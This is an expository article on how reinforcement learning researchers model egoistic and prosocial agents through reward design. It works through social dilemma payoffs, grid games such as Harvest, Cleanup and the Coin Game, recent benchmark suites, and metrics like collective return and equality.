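# Egoistic and prosocial motivation in reinforcement learning agents

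## Rewards, returns and social dilemmas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, and a designer decides what earns it, so it is a convenient place to model concern for others. An agent rewarded only for the points it wins itself serves as a model of egoism. If the designer adds a term that rises when others do well, or when points are shared fairly, the same learning algorithm produces a prosocial agent. Researchers compare the two mostly in social dilemmas, which are games where all players do better if all cooperate, but each has a reason not to.

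### A single agent

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (the layout of a board, say, or the image on a screen), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that picks the action: for every state, a probability for each thing the agent could do. A good move may pay off only much later, so the next reward alone is a poor measure of a policy. The usual measure is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

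Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + γ³·rₜ₊₄ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) gives two reasons for discounting. With γ below 1, the sum stays finite however long the game lasts, provided the rewards are bounded, and γ sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps reduces a reward to about 35% of its original value. At γ = 0.99, it takes a hundred steps to do roughly the same. The discount applies only to the agent's own future rewards, so an extremely patient agent can still be perfectly egoistic.

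Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example with an agent in a three-cell corridor. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the rightmost cell earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to move right everywhere, which gives an expected return of about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the left one. No single step from the left cell earns a reward, so its value comes entirely from rewards earned on later steps, which is how a distant reward can guide a present action.

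The agent does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action: the return to expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each step then corrects one estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate at the next state − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If a step turns out better than the old estimate, the estimate goes up, and the agent will choose that action more often. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes a random one because it might otherwise never discover a better action. In large environments, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Another family of methods adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, raising those of actions that led to better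 returns than expected. Neither procedure depends on where the reward came from or whose welfare it tracks.

### Several agents

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game. All agents act simultaneously, and the current state and their actions determine the probability of each possible next state. Each agent receives its own reward, which may depend on every agent's actions, and therefore has its own return. The usual measure of how well the group does is the collective return, which is the sum of all agents' returns.

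The effect of prosocial motivation depends on how the agents' rewards are related. If every agent receives the same reward, an agent that raises its own return raises everybody's, so egoism and concern for others lead to the same behaviour. If two agents' rewards always sum to zero, every outcome has the same total, so concern for the total favours no outcome over another. The difference between egoistic and prosocial agents appears between these cases, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Garrido-Merchán calls such rewards general-sum and puts every social dilemma in this class.

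The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats its co-players as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained their agents this way and described the assumption as a kind of bounded rationality, because no agent reasons about how the others learn. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem only if its co-players' policies are fixed. When the co-players are learning too, the environment changes for each learner and its earlier estimates become outdated. Leibo and colleagues considered this an advantage because they wanted to describe what social behaviour emerges, not compute the best possible play, and real social environments shift in the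 same way.

The usual reference point for where such learners might settle is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Garrido-Merchán describes this in learning terms as a point where one more round of improvement for any single agent changes nothing. The definition does not guarantee that independent learners will reach an equilibrium or that an equilibrium is good for the group. A game can have several equilibria with very different returns.

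### Four payoffs and two reasons to defect

The smallest social dilemmas have two players, two actions and one step. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

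Each of the four payoffs has a conventional letter. R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 the punishment for mutual defection, S = 0 the "sucker" payoff of a cooperator whose co-player defects, and T = 4 the temptation payoff of the defector who takes advantage of a cooperator. For Leibo and colleagues, a game of this shape is a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (3 > 1).
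- R > S: cooperating together beats cooperating alone (3 > 0).
- 2R > T + S: cooperating together also beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 > 4).
- T > R or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect (4 > 3 and 1 > 0).

The two halves of the last condition are called greed and fear. Greed, T > R, means that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it. Fear, P > S, means that defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than being the only cooperator. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses the words only for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, not for emotions, and that is the sensible reading for artificial agents too. In the running example, each difference is 1.

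If the co-player cooperates, the agent earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the co-player defects, the agent earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more in both cases, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true for the co-player. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It gives the two players a total of 2 points, while mutual cooperation would give them 6.

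Let q be the probability that the co-player cooperates. Cooperation then gives the agent an average payoff of 3q, and defection gives 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1, which is one point more whatever q is. An independent learner that starts against a co-player choosing at random will find average payoffs of 1.5 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting, so it will shift towards defection. Its co-player learns from the same payoffs and shifts the same way. As both defect more often, the average payoffs fall towards 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Both agents end up worse off than when they began, though neither ever had evidence in its own rewards that cooperating would have earned it more.

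All of this assumes that the agents' choices cannot depend on earlier rounds. Suppose the game repeats without end and the co-player cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. An egoistic agent that cooperates throughout earns 3 per round, while one that defects at once earns 4 and then 1 in every later round. Steady cooperation gives the higher discounted return whenever γ is above 1/3. So when experimenters compare egoistic agents with prosocial ones, cooperative behaviour alone does not show that an agent's reward includes anybody else's welfare.

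Greed and fear can also occur separately. In the Stag Hunt two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In Chicken two drivers race towards each other, and each would rather be the one who does not swerve. Leibo and colleagues give these payoffs for the two games:

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
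| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates, the other defects |

In the Stag Hunt, an egoistic agent gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, but it doesn't know whether its co-player will cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperating is better when the co-player cooperates more than half the time, and defecting is better below that, so two egoistic learners could settle on either equilibrium, depending on where they start. In Chicken, by contrast, an agent does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. If the players settle into opposite roles, the group earns 5 of a possible 6 points, but these are split 4 to 1.

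Definitions of a social dilemma differ on whether all three games qualify. The psychologist Robyn Dawes's influential 1980 definition requires that defection be the better choice whatever the others do, which is true only of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) argues for a wider definition, in which defection need only be tempting sometimes, as long as everyone ends up worse off when everyone defects. This definition includes all three games, as do the conditions of Leibo and colleagues. Those conditions also apply to dilemmas played over many steps, where cooperation and defection are whole policies and R, P, S and T are the returns those policies earn.

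The wider definition matters for the study of prosocial agents because the three games need different remedies. In a Stag Hunt, two egoistic agents may need only confidence that the other will cooperate. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an egoistic agent earns more by defecting even when it is certain that its co-player will cooperate, so getting it to cooperate requires changing either the game or the agent's reward.

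### Environmental reward and training reward

The payoffs discussed so far are the points the game awards, known as the environmental reward. The learning algorithm uses a training reward chosen by the designer, which can differ from the environmental reward. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) includes this distinction in the agent's objective, which is to maximise the discounted sum of a utility. In standard reinforcement learning, that utility equals the environmental reward. An egoistic agent is trained on its own environmental reward, while the designer computes a prosocial agent's training reward from the environmental rewards of several agents.

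McKee and colleagues illustrate the step with two extreme characters. One is an altruist, for whom the co-player's payoff replaces its own. The other is a competitor, which maximises its lead over the co-player. Applied to the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the two rules give:

| Outcome | Agent's environmental reward | Training reward if altruist | Training reward if competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
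| Agent cooperates, co-player defects | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Agent defects, co-player cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rules of the game have not changed, but the altruist now does better by cooperating, whatever the co-player does, by a margin of 3. The competitor does better by defecting, by a margin of 4, compared with 1 for the egoist. Two altruists would therefore both cooperate and earn 3 points each.

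The second row of the table, though, shows an altruist paired with an egoist. The altruist cooperates and the egoist defects, which gives the altruist the highest possible training reward, 4, but an environmental reward of 0. Judged by training reward, the altruist looks successful even though the egoist is exploiting it. Any comparison between agents with different training rewards therefore has to use the points they receive from the game.

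Psychologists made the same distinction for people decades earlier. Interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in full in 1978, separates the "given" payoffs of a situation from the "effective" payoffs a person acts on, and calls the step between them a transformation. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) describe the given preferences as self-centred and gut-level, such as the impulse to hit back at a hostile partner, and say that broader considerations, including the partner's well-being, then modify them. McKee and colleagues explicitly compare environmental reward to the given payoffs and training reward to the effective ones. Van Lange and colleagues report that some models describe the transformation by the weights a person places on their own outcomes, on the other's outcomes and on equality between the two. A designer can include each of these weights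 in a reward function.

The parallel is loose in how it treats concern for one's own long-term future. For Van Lange and colleagues, the given payoffs reflect short-term self-interest, so this concern is part of the transformation. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor expresses it, and a purely egoistic agent has it from the start. If an agent with γ = 0.99 leaves a few fish in the pond for its own later use, it has moved away from the given payoffs in the psychologists' terms, but it is still egoistic.

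An observer can also read an artificial agent's training reward in its code, though whether a reward amounts to a motive is a separate question. With people, researchers have to infer the effective payoffs from behaviour. *The stability of conditional cooperation* summarises a large body of experiments in which people cooperate more than rational egoists would, but less as the rounds go by. Some researchers attribute this pattern to confusion, arguing that the subjects are mostly selfish and need time to understand the game. Others attribute it to a real concern for fairness or reciprocity.

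## The games used as tests, and what is measured in them

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent cooperates by making a single move that it already knows how to make. Sharing a fishery takes many decisions over a season, and a newcomer has to learn to fish while deciding how much to leave for others. Leibo and colleagues argued that a payoff matrix leaves out most of this. Real dilemmas extend over time, and cooperation is a property of a whole policy, which can be more or less cooperative. Players also know only part of the state of the world, though they see a little of what others are starting to do before they commit themselves.

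The matrix also leaves out how hard a policy is to learn. Two games can produce the same kind of payoffs even though cooperation is simple in one and takes careful coordination in the other, and that difference can determine what an agent learns to do. Researchers therefore turned to small video games on a grid, where agents move around, see the part of the map near them and collect objects worth points.

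### From moves to policies

Grid games have no action labelled "cooperate", so the experimenter has to work out the payoffs R, P, S and T from play. Leibo and colleagues measure a behaviour they can count, such as how often an agent attacks its rival. They classify policies below one threshold as cooperative and policies above another as defecting, and leave those in between unclassified. They obtained both kinds of policy by varying the training conditions. In one game, agents learned peaceful policies when food was plentiful and aggressive ones when it was scarce.

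They then drew policies from the two sets, matched them against each other for an episode, and entered each player's total in a two-by-two table, repeating this until the averages settled. Suppose two peaceful policies collect 60 apples each (R), two aggressive ones collect 35 each (P), and in a mixed pair the aggressor collects 80 (T) and its victim 15 (S). Mutual peace then yields more than mutual aggression, being the victim, or taking turns as aggressor and victim (120 > 95 over two episodes). Greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) are both present, so these invented numbers make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

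A game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, the payoffs found this way satisfy the four inequalities of the one-step dilemma. The definition includes both the game and the two sets of policies, so a map can be a dilemma under some settings and not under others. Leibo and colleagues found settings of both their games that failed the check. The check compares only the policies the experimenter supplies. It can show that a trained defector earns more than a trained cooperator against the same opponent, but a policy that nobody trained might do better than either.

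### Reading a Schelling diagram

With five players the table would need 32 cells, each holding five returns. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with a Schelling diagram, a graph that shows the choice facing one player. The horizontal axis gives k, the number of other players who cooperate. One curve, C(k), shows what the player earns by cooperating as well, and the other, D(k), what it earns by defecting. A game with N players is then a sequential social dilemma under these conditions:

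- C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating with everyone else beats cooperating alone.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

Hughes and colleagues count cooperators in two different ways in their printed formulas. The version above counts only the other players throughout. Applied to the three matrix games already described, it gives:

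| Game | C(0) | D(0) | C(1) | D(1) | Where defecting earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | at both ends: fear and greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | on the left only: fear |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | on the right only: greed |

The number of cooperators tends to fall where the defecting curve is higher, because an egoistic player gains by switching to defection, and tends to rise where the cooperating curve is higher. If the cooperating curve is higher on the left and the defecting curve is higher on the right, the group has an equilibrium near the crossing, with some players cooperating and the rest free-riding on them.

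The N-player conditions have no counterpart to 2R > T + S, the rule that mutual cooperation must yield more than taking turns exploiting each other. This looser definition is useful because in some group tasks it would be wasteful for everyone to do the cooperative job at once.

Hughes and colleagues set up cooperators and defectors themselves rather than waiting for them to emerge from training. In a harvesting game, they forced some agents to cooperate by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas. In a cleaning game, they removed some agents' ability to clean and encouraged the others with a small group reward. Both games passed the check for a social dilemma. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew the same diagrams for four games in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, and found examples of fear alone, greed alone and both together.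 Externality Mushrooms was also designed as a dilemma, but it failed the check in later work.

### The rules of the main games

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Leibo and colleagues attached no points to a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while, which is the greed in the game. The fear comes from being peaceful when the rival shoots. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a player that never fires gets none. Most settings that passed the check were Prisoner's Dilemmas. When apples grow back so fast that one player cannot keep up with them, removing the rival gains nothing, so there is no motive to defect.

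In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when either touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, on the reasoning that two wolves can better guard a carcass from scavengers. Hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner. Leibo and colleagues saw agents coordinate in two ways. Some wolves met first and then hunted, and others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. Depending on the radius and the size of the group bonus, the payoffs matched the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt or Chicken.

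Harvest, or Commons Harvest in later versions, is about a shared stock that the players can exhaust. Apples are worth 1 point, and an empty spot regrows only if there are apples nearby. In the five-player version of Hughes and colleagues, the chance of regrowth at each step depends on how many apples remain within a distance of two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait, if the number stays the same |
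|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

In Harvest, an agent that picks the last apple in a patch gets 1 point immediately, but every agent loses whatever the patch would have produced over the rest of the 1,000 steps. Leaving the apple would be sensible for an agent that had the patch to itself, but in a shared patch another agent may take it. Cooperating therefore means holding back from picking, and it works only if most of the other agents do the same.

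In Cleanup, agents earn points by picking apples in a field watered by a separate river. Waste builds up in the river, which slows the apples' growth and stops it above a certain level. Hughes and colleagues start each episode just past that level, so nobody earns anything until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent can't pick apples while it is in the river. If others are already cleaning, an egoistic agent does better to stay in the field, but if every agent stays there, no apples grow. The group also needs somebody to pick the apples, so not every agent should clean. Four-player Cleanup is one of the games in which Kong and colleagues found greed without fear.

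Both games also let agents punish each other. Hughes and colleagues use a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, an earlier study of a similar commons, a hit temporarily removed the target from play instead. Kong and colleagues removed the beams from Cleanup and made agents stand on the waste to clear it, on an 8 × 8 map with episodes of 100 steps. These and other differences between versions make Cleanup scores hard to compare across papers.

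The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, is the closest of the five to a plain Prisoner's Dilemma. A red agent and a blue agent move on a small grid (5 × 5 in Kong and colleagues' version) that holds one coin at a time, either red or blue. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. A new coin of random colour then appears somewhere else.

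Taking the co-player's coin gives the taker 1 point and the co-player −2, so the pair's total falls by 1. If each agent takes only its own colour, every coin adds 1 to the total. If both take coins of either colour, half the coins are the wrong colour on average, so the expected total per coin is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. Kong and colleagues found both fear and greed in this game.

### Current suites

Cleanup, Commons Harvest and the Coin Game are still in use. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine social dilemmas to run on graphics processors, including these three but not Gathering or Wolfpack. Most of the nine derive from Melting Pot, a 2021 suite that tests agents with unfamiliar co-players. Because agents need many steps of practice in these games, speed matters, and training on the new versions is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's baselines on the same machine.

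SocialJax includes three versions of Commons Harvest. The first is open to all agents. In the second, the apples grow in two rooms with one entrance each, so a single agent can guard a room and keep others out. In the third, each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents. SocialJax also adds Coop Mining, where an agent can dig iron alone for 1 point or join others to dig gold, which gives each miner more points.

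*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) adds hidden rules to Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Agents have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kind of waste in Clean Up, and how an apple's colour and ripeness affect its value and regrowth in Commons Harvest. Each game has tens of millions of possible rule sets. The players are eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, which keep notes across five attempts at the same hidden rules. Every team made up of copies of one model eventually exhausted the apples in Commons Harvest.

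In a team of different models, one cooperative model kept the river, a public good, clean enough for everyone, though this lowered its own return. It could not stop the others from exhausting the orchard, a shared stock that lasts only if nearly everyone shows restraint. The results are preliminary because each model faced only three sets of hidden rules per game. They also do not address the question of egoistic and prosocial rewards, because the models played from instructions and notes and did not learn from the game's points.

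*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) is a suite of twenty games for two to six agents, none of them set on a grid. "Coopetition" is a management term for cooperating and competing with the same partner, as two firms do when they share a factory and sell rival products. Games last 40 to 200 steps in the standard study. At each step, each agent chooses its level of cooperation, a number between zero and its endowment. Formulas turn these numbers into payoffs, and some games also keep a running record of trust, loyalty or reciprocity.

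One of those formulas gives a bonus that depends on the geometric mean of everyone's contributions. If four agents contribute 5 each, the mean is 5, but if one of them contributes nothing, the mean is 0 and none of the four gets the bonus.

For the study of prosocial agents, the useful part is that the user can change the training reward and leave the payoffs alone. If πᵢ is agent i's payoff, the three options are:

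- private: πᵢ
- integrated: πᵢ + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ·πⱼ, summed over the other agents
- cooperative: the average payoff of all agents

The first trains an egoistic agent, and the third gives every agent the same reward. In the second, Dᵢⱼ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much agent j's payoff counts for agent i, and Dᵢⱼ can differ from Dⱼᵢ. In a game modelled on Samsung and Sony's LCD joint venture, Samsung's payoff counts 0.86 for Sony, and Sony's counts 0.64 for Samsung. The Sony agent's own payoff counts 1, so about 46% of its total weight is on Samsung's payoff.

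Pant and Yu interpret that number as how far one firm depends on the other, not as kindness, and two firms that wish each other well can still have low values. The same formula can therefore represent a prosocial preference in one study and a business dependency in another, and nothing in the trained agent distinguishes the two.

Pant and Yu call the separation of payoff from training reward novel among benchmarks, which seems too strong, since Guo and colleagues also train agents in SocialJax on individual, common and partly exchanged rewards without changing the games. Pant and Yu more clearly add seven reference policies derived from game theory, which let an experimenter compare a learner with a calculated equilibrium or social optimum. Four of their games also reproduce the history of real business relationships, with matches of 82% to 98%, but they scored these on their own rubric.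 Even a good match would not show that trained agents behave as firms do.

An agent in Coopetition-Gym chooses its level of cooperation directly, so unlike an agent in the grid games, it never has to learn how to cooperate. Cooperation in Coopetition-Gym is graded and extends over time, two features that Leibo and colleagues found lacking in matrix games, but it is no harder to carry out than defection. Coopetition-Gym is therefore better suited than the grid games to isolating the effect of a reward, but less suited to testing whether an agent can learn to act on it.

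### Collective return and equality

An agent's return measures its performance in a single-agent task, but no single number measures how well a group does in a mixed-motive game. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) introduced four measures, and later papers have reused several of them. The first two, collective return and equality, are calculated from Rᵢ, the undiscounted sum of agent i's environmental rewards over an episode of T steps.

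The first is the collective return, also called efficiency:

U = average over episodes of (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

Dividing the total by T gives points per step, but many papers, including Kong and colleagues', report the total itself, so anyone comparing two figures needs to check the scale. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, each fine one agent gives another lowers the collective return by 51, as much as if 51 apples had gone uneaten. A group can therefore look after its orchard well and still score badly because its agents fine each other so often, so Hughes and colleagues report the number of apples eaten separately.

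A high total can also hide an agent that gets nothing. Equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The numerator adds the difference in return for every pair of agents, counting each pair twice. If five agents earn 100 each, all differences are zero and E = 1. If one earns 500 and the other four earn nothing, four pairs differ by 500, which adds up to 4,000 when each is counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 500 = 5,000, so E = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The collective return is 500 in both cases.

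A score of 0.2 is the lowest five agents can get if none has a negative return. With N agents the minimum is 1/N, so for two agents it is 0.5, which would indicate strong inequality in a group of five. Kong and colleagues report an equality of 0.496 for four agents trained to maximise the group's total in Cleanup. In the run they plot, only two of the four earned anything. If those two had earned equal amounts, the score would have been exactly 0.5.

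Agents can also score high on equality when they all earn very little. Egoistic agents in the same experiment had an equality of 0.824 while earning almost nothing. Kong and colleagues point this out and advise interpreting fairness together with reward.

With negative returns, the formula stops working. Here it is for two agents:

| Returns | Total | E |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 30 and −10 | 20 | 0 |
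| 12 and −10 | 2 | −4.5 |
| 10 and −10 | 0 | undefined |
| −10 and −20 | −30 | 1.17 |

In the last row, two agents lose unequal amounts and score higher than a perfectly equal pair. The third and fourth rows show what happens as the total approaches zero. This problem occurs in the Coin Game, where two agents that grab every coin have an expected total of zero, and it can also occur wherever agents fine each other. Kong and colleagues report an equality of 0.831 for egoistic agents in the Coin Game, which is hard to interpret for this reason. Individual returns are more reliable in such games.

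### Timing and behaviour

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

S = average over episodes of (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that harvests at a steady rate scores about 500, and one that strips the orchard evenly over the first 100 steps scores about 50. A late average is not always a good sign. In Cleanup, a group that takes 600 steps to get round to cleaning will collect all its apples late and score well over 600. The measure works best in Harvest, where apples are there from the start and the danger is that they run out.

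The fourth measure, peace, applies to games in which agents can tag each other out of play. It is the average number of agent steps spent untagged.

Returns alone do not reveal how an agent earned them, so experimenters also count the behaviour that makes each game a dilemma:

| Game | What the experimenter counts | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | beam shots, relative to the time both players are in play | Leibo and colleagues |
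| Wolfpack | wolves present at each capture | Leibo and colleagues |
| Commons Harvest | apples left on the map | Guo and colleagues, in SocialJax |
| Cleanup | waste cells cleaned | Hughes and colleagues |
| Coin Game | coins of the agent's own colour collected | Guo and colleagues, in SocialJax |

These counts can also mislead. In the Coin Game, a fast agent that takes coins of both colours may collect more of its own colour than a slow agent that never takes the other's, so the share of own-colour coins is more informative than the number. Firing a beam is defection in Gathering, but in Harvest it may be used to fine an agent that is emptying the orchard. Even an egoistic agent may clean the river if it would otherwise have no apples to pick.

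## What an agent that maximises only its own return learns

It is useful to call an agent egoistic if it learns only from its environmental reward, meaning the points the game gives it. If "its own return" instead meant the sum of its training rewards, every reinforcement learning agent would count as an egoist, even an altruist whose training reward is the co-player's payoff, because they all maximise their own training reward.

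To test whether an agent is an egoist, one can change the co-player's points while holding the agent's own points fixed at every step. An egoist's training reward stays the same, while an altruist's or a competitor's changes.

Whether an agent counts as egoistic under this definition depends on which parts of its reward come from the game's rules and which parts the designer added. Suppose the rules of a game split every apple equally between two players. An agent that learns from its own points then learns from half the total. Now suppose the rules give each apple to whoever picks it, and a designer averages the two players' points for training. Both agents receive the same learning signal and learn the same policy, but the first counts as egoistic and the second as prosocial. Egoism in this sense describes how an agent's reward relates to a stated game, so examining the agent alone can't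 show whether it is egoistic.

### Reward and motive

A more basic objection is that reward is only a signal the algorithm uses to adjust the policy, which can run without it once training ends. The same training history is also consistent with many different aims. An agent that has learned to walk towards green pixels in Gathering might be said to pursue points, apples or the colour green. Nothing in training separates the three, though a map with green stones would test whether the agent pursues the colour. On this view, the reward explains which behaviour training strengthened, but calling the result "selfish" adds a motive that nobody has observed.

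Leibo and colleagues accept part of this. Psychologists explain differences in human cooperation by factors such as trust, emotion and concern for future consequences, and the agents in their 2017 experiments have no internal variables that directly correspond to these. Researchers also regard the kind of learning these agents use as a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits. Leibo and colleagues therefore limit their model to whatever part of cooperation arises "by habit" rather than conscious deliberation.

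Comparing egoistic and prosocial agents doesn't require assuming that they have motives. "Egoistic" describes the objective that shaped the policy, and the claim is that changing whose points enter the training reward changes what the agent does. Experimenters can test this directly by keeping the game and the algorithm the same. The claim holds best under the conditions of training and gets weaker as the agent meets new maps or unfamiliar co-players. An agent's reward also can't be inferred from its behaviour, since some of the egoistic agents that Leibo and colleagues trained gathered apples peacefully.

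### Where a co-player's losses drop out

In symbols, the Q-learning rule for agent i is:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α·[rᵢ + γ·max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The formula includes agent i's own reward, rᵢ, but not the co-player's reward, rⱼ.

Suppose the red agent in the Coin Game, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, has an estimate of 5 for stepping onto a coin, and its best estimate at the next state is also 5. If the coin is red, the correction to the first estimate is 0.1 × (1 + 4.5 − 5) = 0.05. If the coin is blue, the correction is the same, although the blue agent loses 2 points. That loss goes into the blue agent's table instead, under whatever step the blue agent was taking.

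The blue agent's loss can still affect the red agent indirectly. If the blue agent responds by taking red coins, the red agent's later rewards fall, and the term γ·max Qᵢ(s′, a′) can lower the estimated value of the original theft. This works only if the red agent's observations let it connect the two events. The blue agent's policy may also change between episodes as it learns. Independent learners cannot attribute that change to their own behaviour, because they see it only as a slow drift in the experience they collect. An egoistic agent can therefore teach its co-player to defect without its value estimates reflecting its own part in the change.

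### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues gave each agent its own small neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and trained it on that agent's own points. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and γ was normally 0.99. The share of actions chosen at random fell steadily from 100% to 10%.

In Gathering, the experimenters varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a player stayed out of the game after two hits. They trained the agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, and counted beam shots. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removals were short. A longer removal makes the victim miss more apples, but that loss affects only the victim's learning update, while the shooter gets more time alone with the apples. The differences in aggression emerged early in training and mostly lasted.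 When further learning changed the rate of shooting, it almost always raised it.

In Wolfpack, raising either the capture radius or the team reward relative to the reward for a lone capture increased the average number of wolves present at a capture. These wolves were as egoistic as the shooters in Gathering, and they hunted together more because each of them received more reward for doing so.

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed properties of the learner and left its reward alone:

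| Change to the learner | Shooting in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor γ | more | more |
| Larger store of recent experience | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

They explain the last row by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting with a partner takes more skill than hunting alone. A larger network helps agents learn the harder behaviour, so egoistic agents with larger networks were less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. A larger store of experience gave agents more practice with each other's behaviour, which made it easier to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate in Wolfpack.

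In Gathering, the benefit of firing the beam comes only later, so an agent that gives more weight to later rewards has more reason to shoot. This result, shown in the first row, is more surprising because people often associate patience with cooperation.

### When patience supports cooperation

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the timing is the other way round. Defection pays immediately, and any punishment comes afterwards. A partner that never forgives a first defection follows a policy known as grim trigger. With the running payoffs, the threshold of γ = 1/3 for cooperating with such a partner comes from comparing two returns:

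- cooperate throughout: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)
- defect from now on: 4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

The second line assumes that the agent keeps defecting. Once the partner has stopped cooperating for good, this is the agent's best option because it earns 1 per round instead of 0. Multiplying both returns by 1 − γ shows that cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, or γ ≥ 1/3.

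| γ | Cooperate throughout | Defect from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 13 |

An agent that defects gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round. Postponing the defection does not help, because the agent would face the same gain and losses whenever it defected.

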